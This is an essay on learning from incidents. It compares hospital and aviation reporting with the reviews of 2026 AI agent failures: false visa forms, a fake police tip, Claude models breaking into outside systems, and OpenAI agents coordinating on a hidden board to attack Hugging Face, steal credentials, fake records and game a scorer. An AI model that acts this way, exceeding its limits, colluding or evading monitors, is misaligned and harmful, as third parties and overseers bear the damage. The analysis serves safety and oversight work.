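Suppose a hospital has 1,000 harmful events in a year. Staff recognise 400 of them (40%) and report 80 of those (20%). The hospital then makes care safer, teaches staff what counts as harm and stops punishing honest mistakes. The table compares the result with what might have happened if a new manager had punished everyone who made an error.

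| | Events | Recognised | Reported, of those recognised | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 40% | 20% | 80 |
| After the improvements | 800 | 50% | 50% | 200 |
| After a crackdown | 1,200 | 30% | 10% | 36 |

The improvements cut harm by a fifth, but the hospital receives two and a half times as many reports. Under the crackdown, harm rises by a fifth and reports fall by more than half. A board that judged safety by the number of reports would wrongly conclude that the crackdown had made the hospital safer.

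The inspector general's 2012 figures imply that staff saw about 38% of events as reportable and reported about 36% of those, which gives the 14% that hospitals captured. Because the two shares multiply, raising only one has limited effect. If staff had reported everything they thought reportable, hospitals would still have captured only 38% of events. If staff had recognised every event as reportable but still reported 36% of them, hospitals would have captured 36%. Raising both shares to 60% would also have brought the total to 36%, and is probably a more realistic aim.

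People still read the counts as a measure of safety. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for American charter operators, described a fall in reports as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working. It added that it would check whether "Reporting Fatigue" was to blame. That is the right question, but the reports themselves are not enough to settle it. Its *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) was more careful, saying that the data can direct attention to where risk is concentrated but cannot yet show how much the risk has changed.

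Reports can also mislead hospitals about where the risks are. A hospital that ranked its dangers by the 2012 reports would have spent its money on preventing falls and would have neglected the risks from catheters. Some administrators told the auditors they worried about this.

The number of known AI agent incidents also depends on how many failures people recognise. It went up after the Hugging Face attack because other developers began to recognise their own incidents, so the increase doesn't show that agents had suddenly become more dangerous. Developers can search stored transcripts for failures that nobody reported, which is the equivalent of chart review in medicine.

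### How aviation earns its reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. AOPA, a pilots' association, reports that the airline was United and that United had also told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did not know what to do with the information.

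The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in the first six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive reports because it could also suspend pilots' licences. NASA does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots, so it took over collecting the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work on 15 April 1976.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and descends to the wrong altitude. She fills in a form describing what happened and sends it to NASA by post or online. An analyst can use the name and contact details on a strip of the form to ask her for more information. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her and keeps no copy. The analyst also deletes anything else that might identify her or the other people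 involved. The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for the reports, and its own regulations forbid it to use them against pilots.

The FAA may still learn about the descent from another source and find that she broke a rule. In that case she can produce the stamped strip as proof that she reported it, and the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence. The conditions are strict:

- The violation was inadvertent.
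- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- She sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still attached.

The returned strip lets a pilot prove that she filed a report, while leaving no one else with a record of her identity. The waiver makes silence riskier than reporting, because a pilot who says nothing about a violation risks suspension if the FAA finds out, while one who reports it is protected. A hospital cannot create that incentive merely by telling staff that it will not blame them. An AI company could return a similar strip to its engineers, but only a regulator could offer them the waiver.

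NASA also gives reporters some evidence that the effort was worthwhile. It publishes a monthly newsletter with extracts from reports, keeps a public database, and alerts whoever can fix a hazard. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. It now receives more than 10,000 reports in most months, and has received more than 2.3 million since 1976. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

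The jump from no reports to millions is strong evidence that pilots cared who received their reports. But the confidentiality rules, the waiver and NASA's feedback also encourage reporting, so the jump cannot be attributed to the custodian alone. For the reasons in the arithmetic above, the number of reports also does not show that they made flying safer. NASA ASRS says the system contributed to several changes in cockpit procedure, but accepts that nobody can know how many accidents it prevented.

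### What hospitals copied

Bethune began to question his excuses after reading a book by Carl Macrae, a researcher who had spent three years with airline safety investigators. By then hospitals around the world had built reporting systems modeled on aviation's, and many of their users were disappointed. In 2016 Macrae argued that hospitals had copied the wrong part of aviation's system.

Macrae explained that an airline incident report is short, often ambiguous and sometimes wrong. It is used to alert investigators, who then find out what happened and work with the people involved to fix it. They belong to a safety team that is independent of the reporter's manager and answers directly to the board. In healthcare, he wrote, "we collect too much and do too little". Hospitals put their effort into online forms, databases and elaborate incident categories. Staff often had to report to their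 own boss, who could discipline them, and many heard nothing back. Macrae compared the result to the 47 filing cabinets of old investigations that British Airways had in 1989, most of them of purely historical interest.

Staff report few of the failures that happen, yet there are still too many reports, because so many of them describe the same problems. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the English health service's national system, which is some 340,000 reports of a problem that every hospital already knew about. Staff who have to process these have less time for an unusual report that might reveal a new danger.

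Macrae wanted hospitals to ask for reports of particular kinds of event, such as missing critical equipment, and to change the list as they learned, with a general category for anything else. The inspector general's auditors, who blamed narrow definitions for much of the harm that hospitals missed, might object, but they wanted to know how much harm occurs, while Macrae wanted good material for investigators. A hospital can do both by reviewing a sample of charts to estimate the amount of harm and using reports to find cases worth studying. The *BMJ* article *Incident reporting and patient safety* similarly argues that reporting was never a substitute for systematic data collection, and that a thorough analysis of a few incidents is probably worth more than a quick look at many.

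*Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) suggests that each hospital concentrate on learning from its own reports, because both local and national systems are overwhelmed. This would bring the analysis closer to people who understand the work, and a nurse who filed a report would be more likely to see something change. But hospitals would have no way to learn from each other's reports, just as, before the crash at Dulles, TWA's pilots had no way to hear about the near miss that United's pilots had learned from.

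## What counts as an agent failure and how cases are found

Before AI developers search their agents' transcripts for failures, they have to define what counts as one, because an agent can do the wrong thing for reasons other than a fault in the agent.

### Five ways to get a form wrong

In the visa case that Anthropic disclosed, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form submitted the real one. If a few details were different, this would be a different kind of event.

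| Kind of event | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent failure | The practice form does not load, so the agent finds the real form and submits it, although nobody told it to |
| Misuse | A user tells the agent to flood the State Department with bogus applications |
| Prompt injection | An attacker has hidden text in the practice page telling the agent to submit the real form, and the agent obeys |
| Software fault | The agent submits the practice form, but a bug in the surrounding software sends it to the live website |
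| Poor performance | The agent submits the practice form with the date of birth in the wrong box |

An agent failure is an event in which the agent takes a significant step outside the task its operator set, without anyone telling it to. The first four events in the table could all leave the same bogus application on the same government computer, so the outcome does not show which kind of event it was. The kind matters because the remedies differ. The developer can ban a user who misuses the agent or fix a software bug, but neither would stop an agent that goes looking for the real form. A routine error, such as a date in the wrong box, should be counted in a test score and isn't worth a meeting to review.

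Other people divide these events differently. Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One category covers attacks on AI, including prompt injection and the theft of models. The other covers both misuse and malfunction, so it would include a criminal who gets a model's help with a bioweapon and a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions. At the same workshop, Sean McGregor, who helps run a public database of AI incidents, separated accidents, misuse and security. But in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) also argued that misuse becomes a security incident when the model was supposed to refuse the request.

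A case can belong to more than one category. An agent that obeys hidden text in a web page has been attacked, but it has also followed instructions from a source it had no reason to trust. A reviewer who discards the case because an attacker started it will not find out why the agent complied.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. "Super intelligence" is the US government's preferred term for AI.

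The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set to define the task or maintain human oversight. These limits can be "explicit or implicit". "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act, so an agent's actions count as instructed if it is obeying a prompt injection. A control incident can happen in development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. Raunak and Cihon's working definition of a malfunction, from five months earlier, required harm.

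A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If an engineer found that a supposedly sealed test machine could reach the internet, but no agent had used the connection, that would probably count as a near miss. The emergency physicians of ACEM would instead call it a danger without an event.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery it was supposed to leave alone has caused a control incident without hacking anything.

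The guidance has ten practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; contain the activity and shut it down |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
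| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

Under "Prepare", developers should give an agent only the access its task needs, restrict it to approved network addresses where possible, and state the task's limits clearly. They should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. They should also agree in advance on how to score an incident's severity, run drills, and open a channel for outsiders to report what an agent has done to them.

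Most of what a case review needs comes after the incident. In Hoefer's summary, the developer preserves the evidence, keeps tamper-resistant logs and reconstructs what the agents did. It then conducts a root cause analysis, writes an after-action report and strengthens its controls before the agents restart. An after-action report describes an event and the response to it, to help improve the next response. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), the agencies also want senior executives to hear the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

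The condition on restarting is the most promising part. Hospitals keep treating patients while they analyse a death, and many settle for retraining and posters, but a developer can leave a test switched off until somebody has shown that the fix works. The guidance is voluntary, however, and the agencies left a common severity score for future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists evidence collection and information sharing among the other subjects that need more work.

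### The visa forms and the murder tip

The visa applications fit the definition of a control incident well. Nobody told the model to use the live website, and a practice exercise has an obvious limit even if it is unwritten. Whether the incident was "significant" is more debatable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed one application in May and 19 in August, and that the State Department had processed none of them when they came to light. But they were false submissions to a government, and Hoefer also thinks they look like a control incident.

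The second case is harder. On 18 July 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) identifies the website as PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information to the police. The model used the site's form to claim that it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site contained no description.

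Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Anthropic wrote in its report that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). A defender of the model could argue that it was told to invent a task and perform it, and did so. The action would then count as instructed, and the failure would be Anthropic's for writing a poor test.

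This is better read as a control incident. Permission to submit forms does not cover lying to the police about a murder, and the agencies included implicit limits so that operators would not have to list every forbidden act. If only explicit limits counted, the definition would reward carelessness, because operators that set fewer limits would have fewer incidents to count. The loose instructions still belong in the review as a contributing factor.

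Relying on implicit limits leaves a review open to hindsight bias. After a false tip has reached the police, everyone agrees that the model should have avoided it, and the limit looks more obvious than it was. Reviewers can check for this by asking people who have not heard the outcome to read the instructions and list what they forbid. If few of them mention false statements, the reviewers should put more of their effort into the instructions.

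The model sent the tip, so it was not a near miss, even though the police system flagged it as spam and nobody investigated. A near miss would have been a tip that the model wrote but could not send because the page timed out.

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before the company knew about the tip. Faster detection could have saved more than two months, compared with the days that faster notification would have saved. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Switching off access is a strong remedy in the action hierarchy.

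### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

Anthropic's largest known search covered cybersecurity evaluations, tests in which a model tries to break into practice computers. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests that it believed had involved internet access, found three incidents, and disclosed them on 30 July 2026.

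That search missed a separate batch of affected transcripts. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Anthropic came across the batch in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to give up, but a flaw in the test prevented it. The model then got onto the internet and into a third party's system, where it took a password, gained administrator-level access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it used up its computing budget.

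The first search failed at the earliest step, the choice of which transcripts to examine. Even a good method could not find an incident in records that nobody had included. Chart reviewers can make the same mistake, for example by searching only the surgical wards. The mistake is especially easy to make with agents, because a developer that doesn't know one of its tests was connected to the internet may also be wrong about which others were. The batch turned up when Anthropic had to gather its records for an outsider, a task that requires a company to account for the records that exist as well as those it expects to matter.

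Anthropic then ran a much wider search, which The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes in two stages. Anthropic first scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for closer review. It then used its own models, and tools for examining a model's internals, to work out what had happened. The Global Trigger Tool works on the same principle in hospitals.

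The final count was four incidents:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code. Fifteen third parties installed it, and the model used it to get into a security company's systems.
- A research model for internal use attacked systems that belonged to outsiders.
- In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the website of a real company.
- The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into the third party's system in January.

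According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic found three of the four incidents in the first 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in the missed batch, and found nothing of comparable or greater severity in further analysis. The wide search was therefore mainly useful for checking that the company had not missed a fifth. The count of four leaves out any lesser incidents Anthropic found, so it may not be the total number of times its agents crossed a limit.

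The cases also raise a problem of definition, because Anthropic had asked the models to attack something. The Next Web argues that a model in this position is doing exactly what it was told, but on a false premise. The agencies' definition still covers the attacks, because the intended task was limited to practice machines, and the agencies specifically mention agents that exploit a misconfiguration caused by human error.

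### What a search replaces

A transcript search does not depend on someone, such as a nurse, noticing a failure and having the courage to report it. The police had flagged the murder tip as spam, and the January break-in went undiscovered for seven months. A reporting form for engineers would have helped in either case only if an engineer had noticed the failure.

But the failures still have to be recognised, and with this many records a machine usually does that. At one minute each, 481 million transcripts would take a person working full time about 4,000 years to read, and the 9.2 million flagged ones would take 77 years. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October 2026 that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read, according to CyberScoop. The agencies caution against relying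 on AI alone. An AI monitor might share the blind spots of the model it is checking, or have been set up to look for the wrong thing. A monitor looking for stolen passwords could easily miss a politely worded lie in a web form.

Underreporting is a problem at AI companies as well as on hospital wards. Once Anthropic had found the four incidents, it still had to decide whether to tell anyone. The Next Web points out that Europe's reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, which gives a company with something to hide a reason not to search. CyberScoop reports that many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened in the summer of 2026. This guess covers the whole industry, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's count of four, but it suggests that the people closest to the tests don't think the published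 cases are complete.

### Databases built from public reports

Outsiders cannot search a company's transcripts, so they mostly depend on news stories and company disclosures. McGregor's AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and held 6,173 reports by May 2026. Anyone can submit a report for human review, and both people and software classify the submissions.

A database of this kind covers many companies and many sorts of harm, and no company can keep an entry out by declining to report. But it contains only what journalists and the public noticed, so it favours dramatic failures and visible victims. The January break-in could not have appeared in it until somebody discovered the break-in. The database probably also includes few near misses, because they usually leave nothing for an outsider to see.

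Companies need accident records to improve their products, but McGregor notes that the same records can be used against them in product liability claims. He thinks sharing security information is commercially simpler, since companies already work together to keep attackers out. He also suggests that governments have their own interest in collecting AI accident records because they use a lot of AI.

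Counts from such a database are a poor measure of safety without data on how much people use the technology. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which can become safer per mile while their total accidents rise, because more of them are on the road. Agents have no agreed equivalent of the mile. Runs, steps and hours of work are all possible units, and an agent could look safer by one and more dangerous by another.

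### More cases than meetings

A committee that discusses one case a week can review about 50 a year. Even if only one in 10,000 of Anthropic's flagged transcripts deserved discussion, the committee would have 920 to choose from.

Many of these would be duplicates, because copies of a model tend to fail in the same way. The committee could treat all 20 visa applications as one case, and Opus 4.7's four attacks on the same website as another. It would still need to know how many runs were involved, since a failure that occurs once in ten runs needs fixing sooner than one in a million.

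The committee should have to review all of the most serious cases. Surgeons who had to present every death and complication discussed errors more openly than physicians who could choose which cases to present, and a company has stronger reasons than a physician to choose flattering cases. A sensible rule would be to review every incident in which an agent affected someone outside the company without permission. If these incidents take up all the review time, the company needs more reviewers or fewer agents with access to the outside world.

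For the rest, the committee could reserve some places for cases drawn at random from the flagged transcripts, to show what ordinary failures look like. Random samples are much less useful for finding rare disasters. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no incident, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. Among the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's search did not flag, that rate would still allow for about 470,000 incidents. To show there were fewer than 100, reviewers would have to read about 14 million transcripts and find no incident.

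An easier way to test the search is to plant transcripts of known failures among the others and count how many it flags. If it flags 45 out of 50, it probably misses about a tenth of failures of that kind. The test doesn't measure how well the search finds kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant, which is a good reason to add each newly discovered incident to the test set. It also would not have exposed the error in Anthropic's first search, because the planted transcripts would have been among the 141,000 searched. To catch that error, the company needs to compare a complete list of its test runs with the list of those it searched.

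Ranking near misses and minor incidents by the harm they did would put them all at the bottom. RCA2's scores, which also reflect possible harm and recurrence, would suit them better. The single visa application in May was incomplete and did no damage, but a committee that considered recurrence would have asked how many other runs might meet the same broken practice page, and could have blocked the live website before August.

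## The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI also had early signs in May 2026 of a failure that grew far worse over the summer. In July it was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release through ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can break into a piece of software through a given weakness. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they had improvised, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

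On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reports its investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

### Eight weeks of warnings

The message board began on 12 May, when an agent in training lacked a file it needed and left a request for it in a shared store of software packages. Other agents found the note and added their own. OpenAI's technical report describes what staff saw over the following weeks.

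| Date | Who noticed | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI does not say |
| 27 June | On-call responders, after an alert from a security tool | Agents scanning the internal network and using the package store as a message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
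| 5 July | Incident responders, after the package store crashed | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of the store | Rebuilt the store and removed the agents' credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff who had learned of Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | No sign yet that OpenAI's agents were responsible | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
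| 19 July | Responders, after another alert | Unusual use of internal credentials | Stopped the tests and, the next day, connected them to Hugging Face |

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. This explanation is incomplete, because on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. They may not have passed the news on, or they may have done so and their superiors missed its importance. OpenAI has not said which happened, and a clearer reporting route would help only if staff had not passed the news on. OpenAI's summary omits the 27 June alert. So does the table of events at the end of the technical report, though the table dates dozens of the agents' actions to the minute.

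The decision to let the test continue on 27 June looks terrible now, but it may not have at the time. Agents are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, so staff who traced a network scan to it had an innocent explanation. They might well pass Reason's substitution test, which is whether a comparable colleague would have acted differently. OpenAI concedes that agents can misbehave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Hospital staff had the same difficulty categorizing catheter infections.

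On 5 July, the team treated the break-in as a software problem. It closed the route the agents had used and, in rebuilding the store, happened to wipe the message board. But the agents still had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks the old board was running, so wiping the board did not remove whatever the model had learned from it. Agents were back on the internet at about 00:05 UTC on 8 July and had a new board that afternoon.

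The final alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. At 14:43, according to OpenAI's table, agents stole credentials that let them read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including some belonging to the security tool that had raised the alarm.

### The employees' emails

Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives with a broader concern, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carries a New York Times investigation. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the newspaper's account, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The employees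 said OpenAI added no new security measures.

These two employees told the people with the most power to act, and nothing changed. Fear did not keep them quiet, at least inside the company, so an anonymous reporting form would not have helped. Their experience is closer to the futility that Lean Blog described in hospitals.

Hindsight bias is a danger here too, because a large company receives many warnings and reporters who look back after an attack will find the ones that came true. The emails also concerned monitoring in general, not the message board. But they were specific enough to matter, because OpenAI later named missing monitors as one of the reasons for the incident. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels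 for raising them. This does not answer the employees' complaint, because they had no trouble finding a channel.

### The causes OpenAI named

OpenAI traced part of the agents' behaviour to training, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the exercise that let it reach the original, which it copied, and it received the reward. When OpenAI reviewed stored chains of thought, it found that agents probed their surroundings without authorisation more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data, also became more common.

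This makes it plausible that OpenAI had taught the model to behave as it did in July, but doesn't prove it. The rates might have risen for other reasons as the model became more capable, and OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed".

The evidence about impossible tasks is stronger. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. They rarely gave up, and OpenAI had not given them a good way to report that a task was broken. Once on the board, they tended to adopt one another's goals. One agent had decided that it should not harm a real company's systems, but it went ahead after another agent posted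 "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Missing safeguards were another factor. OpenAI had switched some off to measure the most its models could do. It also had monitors that read models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses, and found that the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

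OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate how good the monitors are, because OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to make them better at spotting this kind of behaviour. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have". The summary also acknowledges that weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated warnings contributed to the incident, but OpenAI did not explain why those weaknesses existed. The executives' alleged reply to the two employees suggests that one explanation is pressure to release models on schedule. OpenAI did not list time pressure among the causes, although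 Reason counted it among the latent conditions that provoke errors.

### Six days on site

Shortly after METR called for independent root-cause investigations of agents' misbehaviour, as The Decoder reported, OpenAI agreed to one. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried it out. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

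OpenAI limited the investigators to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the observation in late May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. None covered the staff, so although the alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within the dates, the investigators' task did not include asking why people responded as they did. The investigators also could not assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies.

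METR took no payment, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records. It valued that use at about $400,000, which was an expense of doing the work and so is a weak reason for suspicion. METR's lack of access to the research model mattered more, because the investigators could not test how the model behaved in new situations. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of the model too. That was sensible after such an attack, but it meant METR could not say whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

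The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for records. On the first visit they received about 80 transcripts, then another 200, and only on the last day a full copy of the message board. During the second visit they checked how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

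OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The final collection of about 1,300 included transcripts from the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR had asked for broader records before the second visit, but OpenAI had preferred to continue with the records it had already shared because gathering more would take time. It changed course after METR's draft report noted that important events might be missing. The investigators could not require OpenAI to share anything, but they could report publicly that records were missing.

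METR and Redwood Research's access also let them correct OpenAI's account of the likely motive for the attack. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks online. The investigators found that the agents could produce the right answer to any task within hours of setting up the board. The agents mostly wanted to get information about ExploitGym's automatic scorer from Hugging Face, because they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore have done little to stop the agents, which already had them.

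The evidence for this conclusion is imperfect, because agents had faked some of the records and AI models did most of the reading. Even so, two teams that looked at the same incident differed in what they emphasized about its cause, which is a good reason to have more than one team review an incident.

### What METR could publish

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from agents' chains of thought. Their private report had used more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the others. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, apart from what METR discloses in the report. METR also changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

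METR disclosed in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" about drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

There is no good reason to think that METR changed a number to please OpenAI. But readers cannot tell which findings METR would have stated more bluntly, or placed earlier, if it had not needed another invitation. METR was honest to admit this, and most investigators in its position would probably have kept quiet. Still, the admission does not remove the pressure, and the next outside team will face it too. A public investigator with legal powers would not depend on an invitation to return.

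### Strong locks, weaker rules

The table ranks OpenAI's main remedies by the action hierarchy, with remedies lower the more they depend on staff or the model behaving well. OpenAI did not rank them itself.

| Strength | OpenAI's remedies |
|---|---|
| Stronger | Block high-risk tests from the open internet with two independent layers of controls; run agents' code in isolated virtual machines; remove the package store from the test environment |
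| Intermediate | Monitor chains of thought and alert staff automatically; pause a test unless staff can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false; reward models for stopping when a task is broken |
| Weaker | Write clearer criteria for escalating a concern; specify which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a test |

This list is much better than what most hospitals produce. OpenAI also stopped training the research model and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested the new safeguards.

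The barriers are still incomplete, because high-risk tests may use a controlled service that provides stored copies of internet content. In May, agents used a service of this kind to create a repository on Hugging Face and build a relay to the wider internet. The package store was also a permitted exception to the ban on internet access. OpenAI says it has put stricter controls on such services, but its reviewers should still check the exceptions first.

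Training a model to stop safely is hard to place in the hierarchy. It is stronger than retraining a nurse because it reaches every copy of the model. But it could fail in situations the training did not cover, and OpenAI's agents had already taken action that they recognised as unauthorised.

The 30-minute rule is the most interesting remedy because it reverses the default. On 27 June the test continued because nobody thought they needed to stop it. Under the new rule, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the test unless they can show that the alert is false. If the rule had applied on 19 July, they should have paused the tests by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents stole the credentials for OpenAI's secrets. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, so a person or monitor must first recognise that an alert is severe. The scan on 27 June might not have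 qualified. In August OpenAI was still building a system to shut down tests automatically if staff did not respond.

The remedies for escalation are therefore weaker than those for containment, even though failures of escalation gave the agents nearly eight extra weeks. The plan also falls short of RCA2, which requires a named person, a date and a measure for every action. OpenAI names no one responsible for individual actions and gives few deadlines. It does set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, which outsiders could check if OpenAI published the results.

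### A precedent for whom?

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had promised in July to publish a report, when other AI executives were demanding more details. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

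Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contained almost no direct quotations from the models' reasoning and no account of what employees were thinking. The summary does quote the agents at length, so only the complaint about employees still holds. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents and that Hugging Face's own report had more technical evidence. METR described part of these instructions, which told the agents to use only the intended weakness and warned them that other methods would fail.

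An opinion piece excerpted in OODA Loop's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* argued that the problem went beyond OpenAI and that governments, safety researchers and AI companies were all unprepared for what AI could already do.

The best defence of OpenAI is that it acted voluntarily. Platformer pointed out that no American rule required it to publish so much, and that letting in outside researchers was also its choice. METR praised OpenAI for bringing investigators in while its own inquiry was still under way, answering questions openly and sharing more data on request, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. If OpenAI had received only criticism, other companies might have decided to say less.

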